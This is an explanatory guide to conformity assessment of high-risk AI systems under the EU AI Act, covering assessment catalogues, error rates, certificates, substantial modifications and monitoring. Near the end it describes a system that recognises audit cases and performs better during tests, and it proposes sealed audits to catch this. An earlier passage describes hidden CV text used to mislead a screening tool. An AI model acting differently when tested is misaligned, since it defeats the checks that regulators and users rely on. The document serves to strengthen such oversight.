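Poretschkin and colleagues give a written rule for the last step. A system is not trustworthy if the risk is unacceptable in any relevant dimension, and it is trustworthy if the risk is negligible in all of them. In all other cases, the assessor may call the system trustworthy only after showing that conflicts between dimensions make the remaining risks practically unavoidable and justifying which dimension took priority.

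Under this rule, the recruitment tool fails because it rejects many suitable people for sending a scan. This is an unacceptable risk under reliability, and good results for fairness or transparency cannot make up for it.

Suppose the company repairs this fault and then replaces its model with one that is slightly less accurate but easier for recruiters to interpret. The assessor might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for transparency. The Act would still require the company to show that the new level of accuracy was appropriate.

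The catalogue is more flexible than the Act. An assessor using it can skip a whole dimension because the possible damage is low, and can tolerate a documented shortfall. The Act allows neither for an essential requirement that applies to a provider's system. The first German edition of the catalogue appeared in July 2021, three years before the Act was final, so a provider using the catalogue has to match its results to the Act's current text.

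### A trial on emotion recognition

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried the catalogue on RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the emotions on a viewer's face. They found that the catalogue structured the assessment well but was cumbersome and slow to use. The emotion recognition software was no longer maintained by a development team, so the researchers could record its faults but not correct them.

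In a second trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt the software, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The model classifies faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (higher means less certain) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
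| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 percentage points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |

The most useful finding was that the original model's confidence was only 27%. Spreading probability evenly across the four categories would give each one 25%, so 27% is close to complete uncertainty. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this, and the researchers found it only when they tested the model themselves.

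They concluded that the improved version satisfied the catalogue for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above their minimum of 60%, and they judged the gaps between women and men and between racial groups acceptable. This is a reasonable result for a trial of the method, but weak evidence that the system is trustworthy, for several reasons:

- They examined only two of the six dimensions. Others also had a medium rating, and they left those out for lack of time. The catalogue's own rule requires a judgement on every dimension with a medium or high rating.
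- Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was only 45.61%. If every age group had to reach 60%, the system would fail.
- The improved model may be overconfident, because its confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy.
- The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the improvement.
- The researchers assessed a system they had built themselves.

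They accepted the poor result for older people because they could not find more training images and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would need to be solved before the system was put to other uses. Under the Act, this argument would hold only if the intended purpose excluded older people, which would be hard to do for an artwork open to anyone.

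Neither the Fraunhofer catalogue nor CEDAR-42001 is a legal conformity assessment procedure, and Autischer and colleagues say this about their own trial. A provider that completes either method must still follow the procedure required for its system under Article 43. For emotion recognition, that currently means going to a notified body.

### When requirements conflict

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of credit-scoring software. More personal data usually make the scores more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less. The most accurate model may be one that experts cannot interpret. The controls that let staff intervene could also give an attacker another way in.

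Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider such interactions and find "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements". The balance concerns the measures, whose purpose is still to fulfil all the requirements. The provider may therefore choose among designs that each comply, but doing well on some requirements does not make up for failing another.

Engineers can resolve many conflicts by looking for another design. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to a page so that computers can search it. The recruitment company could solve its problem with scans by letting the tool read that layer, but applicants could then hide invisible praise in their CVs to mislead the tool. Deleting all invisible text would stop the manipulation but make some scans unreadable to the tool again.

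Robustness and cybersecurity seem to conflict here, but the company could avoid this by turning every page into an image and having the tool read only what a person would see. The assessor should therefore ask which other designs the company tried before accepting a weakness in either one as unavoidable.

If no design meets all the requirements, the system cannot conform for its intended purpose. The company could narrow that purpose, for instance to applications that people enter in an online form, and assess the system again.

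### Missing evidence

Averaging the scores rewards a company for skipping a check. If the recruitment company had not tested its system against Article 15 and had left that score blank, its average would have been 93, from the other six scores. Because it ran the test and found a fault, its average was 87.6.

The Act avoids this problem by requiring the provider to demonstrate conformity, so a requirement without evidence blocks approval just as a failed one does. The assessor should still record the two differently because they require different work. The tool needs a new design to fix its failure on scans, but may only need a larger test to show whether it is accurate for applicants over 55.

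Surve and colleagues applied their 159 questions to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. The researchers could answer only 51 of the questions from public records, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities.

Accident reports describe what went wrong and seldom mention routine work that went well, so the results do not show that Cruise failed 98% of the standard. The researchers correctly marked the other 108 questions "not assessed". In a conformity assessment, those 108 gaps would have prevented approval even if all 51 answers had been positive.

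Evidence can also conflict. The fictional robot maker's records listed some safeguards as in place, but nothing in its operating records showed that staff used them. An assessor should normally give more weight to records of what people did than to a statement of what they planned, and should explain this choice in the finding.

### How errors add up

Requiring a system to pass every check means rejecting some compliant systems, because checks sometimes fail them wrongly. If seven independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of compliant systems, the chance that a compliant system passes all seven is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. About 30% of compliant systems would therefore be rejected.

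Adding checks makes a compliant system more likely to fail at least one by mistake. With the 66 checks in the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, an error rate of 5% per check would cause about 97% of compliant systems to fail at least one. That rate may also be too low, since even the recruitment company's larger test of applicants over 55 could fail one time in five by chance. If all seven checks had that higher error rate, 79% of compliant systems would fail at least one.

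Averaging the results would reduce these false alarms, but only by letting real failures through. It is better to make each check more reliable. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, each of the seven checks would have to wrongly fail a compliant system only about 0.7% of the time. The company can reach that rate by using larger samples. If it lowered its thresholds instead, it would also pass more systems that do not comply.

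The assessor should treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, because the fault may lie in the test. But repeating the test can hide a real fault. If a check misses a real fault 20% of the time, a company that runs it up to three times on an unchanged system has a 49% chance of getting a pass. The company should look for the cause first, set the size of any second test in advance, and report both results.

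### Findings that depend on each other

The 30% figure is based on the assumption that the checks' errors are independent. If all seven checks always erred together, only 5% of compliant systems would fail. However the errors are related, the share of compliant systems that fail cannot exceed 35%, the sum of the seven error rates.

Shared errors are a serious problem when a system has a fault, although they seem harmless in that calculation. Suppose the same panel of recruiters supplies the answers treated as correct in the tool's accuracy test, its comparison of men and women, and its test of whether users notice mistakes. If the panel undervalues people who have taken career breaks, the tool could wrongly pass all three tests. The assessor would then see positive findings on three requirements that all depend on the same panel's judgement.

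The assessor can check whether findings share a source by listing the data, people and software behind each one. Where several findings do, at least one of them needs support from another source. The recruitment company could have a second panel judge a sample of the applications without showing it the first panel's answers.

### Review from outside the testing team

People who have spent months testing a system have usually formed an opinion of it before they combine the results. Someone who took no part in the tests should therefore review the findings before anyone makes the decision. The reviewer of the recruitment tool could check that:

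- every applicable requirement has a finding, with evidence for the version the company intends to sell
- the company fixed its rule for combining findings before it saw the results
- nobody changed a grade from major to minor without new evidence
- the overall residual risk is acceptable, and not only the risk from each hazard

The reviewer should see the evidence before the team's conclusion. For example, the team can give the reviewer the evidence for ten findings without the grades, ask the reviewer to grade them, and compare the results. If the reviewer and the team disagree on four of the ten, the grading rules are too vague to support a decision.

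Review helps most when the reviewer can make different mistakes from the team. If the team misses a serious fault 20% of the time and the reviewer independently does the same, both miss it only 4% of the time. But a reviewer who only reads the team's report will probably miss whatever the report leaves out, so both still miss the fault close to 20% of the time. Poretschkin and colleagues similarly note that an assessor's own tests give more assurance than the developer's documented results.

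A second opinion also adds false alarms, so the reviewer's objection should lead to further investigation, not automatic rejection. The company must also settle who decides if the disagreement continues. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend that an authority within the organisation confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. In the recruitment company, this could be a senior manager who is not responsible for sales. The manager could decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but could not approve a tool that fails an essential requirement.

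## Declaring conformity and keeping it valid

After a positive judgement, the provider still has to sign a declaration, affix the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, register the system before selling it. The judgement also has to remain true, but the recruitment company may retrain its tool every month, and the applications the company receives will change even if the tool doesn't. The Act therefore has rules on how long an assessment remains valid and what invalidates it.

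### The EU declaration of conformity

Under Article 47 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the provider draws up a written declaration for each high-risk system. Annex V lists what it must contain:

- the system's name, type and any other reference that identifies it
- the name and address of the provider or its authorised representative
- a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility
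- a statement that the system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU law that requires such a declaration
- a statement that the system complies with EU data protection law, if it processes personal data
- any harmonised standards or common specifications the provider used
- the notified body's name and number, the procedure it followed and the certificate it issued, where there is one
- the place and date, a signature, the signatory's name and function, and the company they sign for

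The Act doesn't specify how senior the signatory must be. A senior manager who has seen the findings is a better choice than a lawyer who has seen only the form, because the declaration covers more than the assessment does. For example, neither Annex VI nor Annex VII includes a check on data protection, so the recruitment company needs separate evidence before it can sign the declaration's statement on data protection.

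The provider assumes responsibility for compliance with the essential requirements when it draws up the declaration, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. If the system doesn't comply, the provider faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the limit is the lower figure. The maximum fine is therefore €1.2 million for a small company with a turnover of €40 million and €60 million for a corporation with a turnover of €2 billion. Giving incorrect information in response to a request from authorities or notified bodies carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

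The Act gives a wrongly rejected job applicant no right to compensation. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination rules, and could try to use the declaration as evidence of what the company had promised.

A manufacturer whose product falls under several EU laws signs one declaration that covers them all. The provider must keep the declaration up to date, translate it for the countries where it sells the system, and give authorities a copy on request.

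### CE marking, registration and records

The provider uses the CE marking to show that the system meets the requirements. For software, Article 48 provides for a digital marking that users can easily reach through the interface or a machine-readable code, so the recruitment company could put it on the tool's login page. If a notified body took part, as with the stadium system but not the recruitment tool, its identification number follows the marking. Buyers can therefore see whether anyone outside the company checked the system.

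The provider must also register itself and any Annex III system in an EU database before the system reaches the market. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and Article 49 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of a product law. The public can read most entries. They include:

- the intended purpose, the data the system uses and its basic logic
- the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market
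- the certificate and its expiry date, where there is one
- the declaration of conformity
- the instructions for use

A rejected applicant could look up the accuracy the company claims, because the instructions must state it, but could not see the tests behind the figure. For police, migration, asylum and border systems, the provider leaves the declaration and the instructions out of the entry, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

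Public authorities that use an Annex III system must also register their use. If they find that the provider has not registered the system, they must not use it.

The provider must keep the declaration, and anything a notified body issued or approved, for the same ten years as the technical file. A system that stays in use for twelve years could therefore outlast the duty to keep its file. Each member state decides how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt.

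Mistakes at this stage count as "formal non-compliance" under Article 83. A market surveillance authority that finds a missing marking, a faulty declaration or no registration tells the provider to correct it. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict sales or have the system recalled, even if it works well.

### The emergency exception

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a particular system in its own country before the assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is temporary, and the provider must finish the normal procedure without undue delay.

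The exception postpones the procedure, but the authority may still authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the essential requirements. Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency call centre, and the region wants software that ranks calls by urgency. The authority would in effect have to carry out its own assessment within days, using whatever tests the provider had finished.

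Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before it is authorised if the danger is urgent enough, provided they request authorisation during or shortly after the use. If their request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the system's results. This remedy is weak after a flood, for example, because discarding the results can't change which caller got the first ambulance.

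The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, leaving out sensitive police data. They have 15 days to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. For products under Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the product's own law apply.

### How long a certificate lasts

A notified body's certificate is valid for the period it states, up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The provider can ask for extensions, each subject to the same limits and a reassessment. If the stadium company gets a four-year certificate in December 2027, it will need a new assessment by December 2031. Harmonised standards may cover all the essential requirements by then, and the company could presumably switch to internal control and no longer be subject to outside surveillance.

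The five-year limit is harder to apply to Section A products, because Article 44 concerns certificates issued under Annex VII, while manufacturers of these products get their certificates under product law. In practice, the validity period in the product law will probably matter more.

While a certificate is valid, the notified body checks that the provider still follows its approved quality management system. Under point 5 of the European Commission's online text of Annex VII, it carries out periodic audits, writes a report on each and may test the certified systems again. The annex doesn't set the audit frequency, so a customer comparing two certificates should ask how often each provider is audited.

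The provider must also tell the notified body before it changes the quality management system or adds another AI system to it. The body then decides whether its approval is still valid.

If the body finds that a system no longer meets the essential requirements, it sets a deadline for correcting the fault. If the provider misses that deadline, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Its action must be proportionate to the problem, and it must give reasons. For example, if an audit shows that the stadium system flags far more innocent visitors under new floodlights, the body could restrict the certificate to daytime matches until the company has retrained the system.

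Article 44 does not specify whether stadiums may keep using copies they bought before a certificate expired or the body withdrew it. If the system itself no longer complies, Article 20 obliges the company to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It is less clear what must happen if the certificate expired only because the renewal was late.

Internal control has none of this outside supervision.

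| Question | With a notified body (Annex VII) | Internal control (Annex VI) |
|---|---|---|
| When does the assessment expire? | After the period on the certificate, at most four years for Annex III systems | Never, unless a substantial modification calls for a new one |
| Who audits the provider afterwards? | The notified body, periodically | No notified body; an authority may investigate |
| Who decides whether a change needs a new assessment? | The notified body | The provider |
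| Who can act if the system stops complying? | The provider, the notified body and the authorities | The provider and the authorities |

A recruitment tool that passes its conformity assessment in 2027 could still be on sale in 2037 without a second one. The company would have to monitor the tool throughout, but no one would have to reassess the whole system by a fixed date.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

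Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the existing customer uses the modified system. Article 3(23) defines a change after market entry as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The word "affects" is hard to apply, because a provider often cannot know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system, and by then it has done much of the work of a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes Recital 128, which is broader than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The definition is binding, but a cautious provider would test after any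 change that could plausibly affect compliance and record why it did or didn't repeat the assessment. The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply the rule.

The provider of a system with an Annex VII certificate must report to the notified body any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body can then require a new assessment or, for a smaller change, approve it and add a supplement to the certificate.

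A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. The definition of substantial modification has the same effect for other systems, because it excludes planned changes.

The plan has to be specific enough for an assessor to judge. For example, the recruitment company could plan to retrain its tool every month on applications from the same countries and occupations, with the same model design. It would release a new version only if a fresh sample supported 90% accuracy overall and for each named group, and would otherwise keep the old one. A plan that said only "we will improve the model regularly" would be too vague, because it could cover almost any change.

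Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25, if the system remains high-risk. An employer that retrained the recruitment tool on its own staff records might therefore have to carry out the new assessment itself.

### Four kinds of change

**Retraining on new data.** Monthly retraining within the plan above is not a substantial modification. If the company adds applications from Poland, which the plan doesn't cover, it can no longer rely on the exemption. It will probably need a new assessment, because the original evidence on data and bias doesn't include Polish applicants, and selling the tool in Poland may also change its intended purpose. The answer is less clear for unplanned retraining on more data of the same kind. If thorough tests show the same results for every group, the company can reasonably conclude that compliance is unaffected.

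If the supplier retires the language model on which the company built its tool, replacing that model will usually be a substantial modification. The new model may also be right 92% of the time but make its mistakes on different people, so the old test reports no longer describe the product. The company could try to plan for the change, but Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes and their effect on performance, which is hard to write for a model that doesn't exist yet. At the least, its contract should bar the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

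**A new user group.** The company leaves the code unchanged but starts selling the tool to firms that recruit 16-year-old apprentices. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical file and sales materials, so an advertising campaign can change that purpose and trigger a new assessment. If the original purpose already covered apprentices and the company tested the tool on them, selling to these firms does not trigger a new assessment.

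**A security patch** that closes a hole in the login page does not normally affect compliance. A patch that deletes hidden text from CVs could make some scans unreadable to the tool, as described earlier. The company can check by running the same applications through the tool before and after the patch. Identical marks are good evidence that the patch is harmless, but if 40 marks in 1,000 differed, the company would need to explain why. Article 43 has no exemption for urgent patches, so it makes sense to include routine ones in the plan.

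### What happens in use

A system can also stop complying when nobody has changed it. If applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, a CV-screening tool may become less accurate even though its code is the same. This loss of accuracy is not a substantial modification, because that term covers only changes to the system, but post-market monitoring is meant to detect it.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following the monitoring plan in its technical file, and to evaluate whether the system still meets the essential requirements. Much of the data must come from deployers, who have to monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police face recognition system may never learn about some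 of the system's worst errors.

If the provider has reason to believe the system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform those who sell and use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authority and any notified body that certified the system.

Serious incidents have deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

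| Serious incident | Latest report to the authority |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Reporting works best for sudden events. If the recruitment tool unlawfully discriminates against older applicants, that is a serious incident, but it may appear only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. The company should state in its monitoring plan how large a difference between groups will trigger an investigation. Otherwise, it could argue for months that it was not yet "aware" of an incident.

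After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Retraining the faulty model could destroy evidence, so the provider should first save an exact copy.

A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect that a system poses a risk must carry out its own evaluation. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, normally no more than 15 working days. If the provider fails to act, the authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and authorities in those states must restrict the system too.

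The correction may itself be a substantial modification. The stadium company could not retrain its system, test it and obtain a notified body's approval in 15 working days, so it would probably have to disable the system in the meantime.

Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. If the fault lies in a harmonised standard, the Commission can start a procedure against that standard, which affects every provider that relied on it.

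### When a changed system is still the same system

In a May 2026 paper, Ferrario, an ethics researcher in Zurich, argues that these rules depend on an old philosophical question about when a thing that changes remains the same thing. Ferrario distinguishes between asking whether a single system is still the same after a change and asking whether two systems that exist at the same time, such as one product sold under two names, are the same.

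The main example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a respiratory disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model nightly for about a month. It also adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists the system is the same because its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

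Ferrario compares three things before and after the changes:

1. **Function:** what the system is designed to do.
2. **Trustworthiness profile:** the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and how the provider measures them.
3. **Trustworthiness level:** how well the system meets those commitments overall at a given time.

The system remains the same only if all three do. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so unless the provider had planned for them, the hospital has a new system. The result would probably be the same under the Act, since these unplanned changes directly affect several essential requirements. The hospital may also have become a provider under it through its engineers' work.

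The third item goes beyond the Act's definition. Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy and safety into a few broad levels. A drop from "high" to "medium" would prompt the provider to consider a reassessment, but fluctuations within a level would not. This would catch gradual decline that no single update caused.

A combined level can hide a failure in one measure. In Ferrario's scheme, a temporary fall in one measure may be tolerable if the others stay high, but under Article 8 a system that fails one essential requirement does not comply. A provider could use the levels as an extra warning, but it would still need a separate limit for each requirement.

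The paper's stronger point is that the Act has no test for whether two systems that exist at the same time are the same system. The provider in the example has licensed its software to twelve healthcare institutions. If one of them discovers a fault, the authority has to decide whether the others have the same system and need the same correction. EU medical device law comes closer to such a test, because it lets manufacturers reuse clinical data from an "equivalent" device if the two are similar enough technically, biologically and clinically.

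Ferrario proposes a checklist for such cases. An auditor compares the two systems' intended purposes, then their metrics and thresholds, and finally their current performance. If all three match, the auditor records which evidence carries over and for how long. If any of them doesn't, each system needs its own evidence. Nobody has yet tried the checklist on a real dispute, but authorities could use the first two steps now, because the technical files should already contain the necessary information.

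### Conformity as a measured rate

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a larger change. In this paper from October 2026, conformity is a failure rate that holds for a stated mix of cases, with a stated confidence, until a stated expiry date. The table applies its quantities to the recruitment tool with invented values.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, identified by a digital fingerprint | Version 3.2 |
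| Declared mixture | The share of each kind of case in real use | 80% German and 20% Polish applications |
| Failure threshold | The failure rate that the system must stay below | 10% |
| Certification level | The highest acceptable chance of approving a system that fails too often | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | The acceptable chance of a false alarm during use | 5% |
| Horizon | The number of cases after which the approval expires | 50,000 applications |
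| Fallback | What replaces the system after an alarm or expiry | Recruiters read every application |
| Permitted policies | The ways in which the system may act | It may rank applicants but not reject them |

The approval test works like the confidence bounds used earlier for the 90% claim. With a threshold of 5%, a certification level of 2.5% and 400 test cases, the system may fail at most 11 times, or 2.75% of cases. This limit is below the 5% threshold to allow for chance in the test results.

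The declared mixture matters because a company could choose an easy one. The tool in the earlier example, which handled Polish applications badly, would pass a 10% threshold if the company declared only German ones. With the real mixture of 80% German and 20% Polish applications, its failure rate would be 11.4%, above the threshold.

deVadoss would compare the declaration with real traffic and charge a penalty that grows with the squared differences. Here they are (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, multiplied by a weight that the regulator sets. In simulations, companies whose systems failed too often won approval 45.7% of the time without a penalty. With a weight ten times the value of approval, the figure fell to 0.2%.

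#### The error budget

The error budget limits how often assessors approve a bad system, not how many mistakes the system itself may make. A provider that retests after every update needs such a budget because the risk of a wrong pass adds up over repeated tests, as it does across groups. If the recruitment tool's true accuracy were exactly 90%, the chance of at least one wrong pass in twelve monthly tests at 95% confidence would be about 46%.

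deVadoss compares three ways of spending a 5% budget. A company can use the full 5% for every test. It can halve the allowance each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Or it can use "alpha-investing", in which each approval earns a larger allowance for later tests and each failed test reduces it. The table shows the results of simulations with 24 assessments in a row, in which the unacceptable systems failed exactly at the threshold.

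| Rule | Acceptable systems approved | Series with at least one wrong approval | Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 5% each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

The halving rule prevents almost all wrong approvals, but after about fifteen assessments hardly any good system can pass. deVadoss leaves the choice between the rules to policymakers, but notes that alpha-investing guarantees a limit on the share of wrong approvals, which is arguably what a regulator cares about. In this simulation, alpha-investing did slightly worse than the simplest rule on all three measures, but its guarantee would matter more if most of the systems were bad.

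#### What it would add to the Act

deVadoss points out that the Act does not specify how confident an assessor must be, how long that confidence lasts, or what share of approved systems may be unacceptable. The criticism that the Act's assessments have no expiry is only partly right, because notified bodies' certificates do expire. It is accurate for internal control, which covers most Annex III systems.

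An expiry date would be the easiest part to adopt, and nothing in the Act prevents it. The recruitment company could state in its monitoring plan that its accuracy finding lapses after 50,000 applications or one year, and that recruiters take over if it hasn't completed a new test by then.

Other parts of the proposal would demand far more, such as a "sealed" audit, in which an auditor secretly selects real cases in advance and judges them only after the system has processed them, so the system cannot recognise the test and behave better during it. In one calculation, a system that failed 6% of the time in use recognised every test case and failed 60% less often on them. An ordinary audit with a 5% threshold approved it 74% of the time, and a sealed audit 0.2% of the time. But the recruitment company would have to let an independent panel read real people's applications, which raises data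 protection questions.

Checking how a system treats small groups also requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of approving an acceptable system for one group, an auditor needs 312 cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample would need 31,200 cases. If the company knew who belonged to the group, the panel would need to judge only those 312, but the company would still have to search about 31,200 applications to find them. Without this work, an audit can miss failures that affect a small group. In the same example, an audit of 400 cases approved the system 85% of the time even though it failed 15% of the group, three times the threshold.

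Continuous monitoring has limits too. In another simulation, the monitor raised an alarm after an average of 55 cases when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%. When the rate rose to 8% instead, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in only 45% of the runs.

deVadoss also wants incident reports to include the cost of the fallback. A company can always reduce its AI incidents by switching the system off, but recruiters make mistakes as well and take longer. If the tool fails 20% of the time and recruiters 1%, switching saves 0.19 failures per application. It is worthwhile only if the extra cost of a recruiter's work is less than the harm of those 0.19 failures. The calculation requires someone to put a price on a wrongly rejected applicant.

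The proposal fits the Act badly in two ways. It treats any change to the configuration as a substantial modification, so even a harmless security patch would end the approval and use up part of the error budget. It also assumes a known mix of cases, but a provider sells one system to many employers, each with different applicants. The provider would need either a separate claim for each employer or one based on an average across employers, which might not fit any of them.

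A failure rate can't replace the whole assessment either. It suits accuracy and parts of robustness, but not the technical file, which is either complete or incomplete. The paper's evidence comes entirely from calculations and simulations, and deVadoss proposes a trial on a real software agent as the next step.
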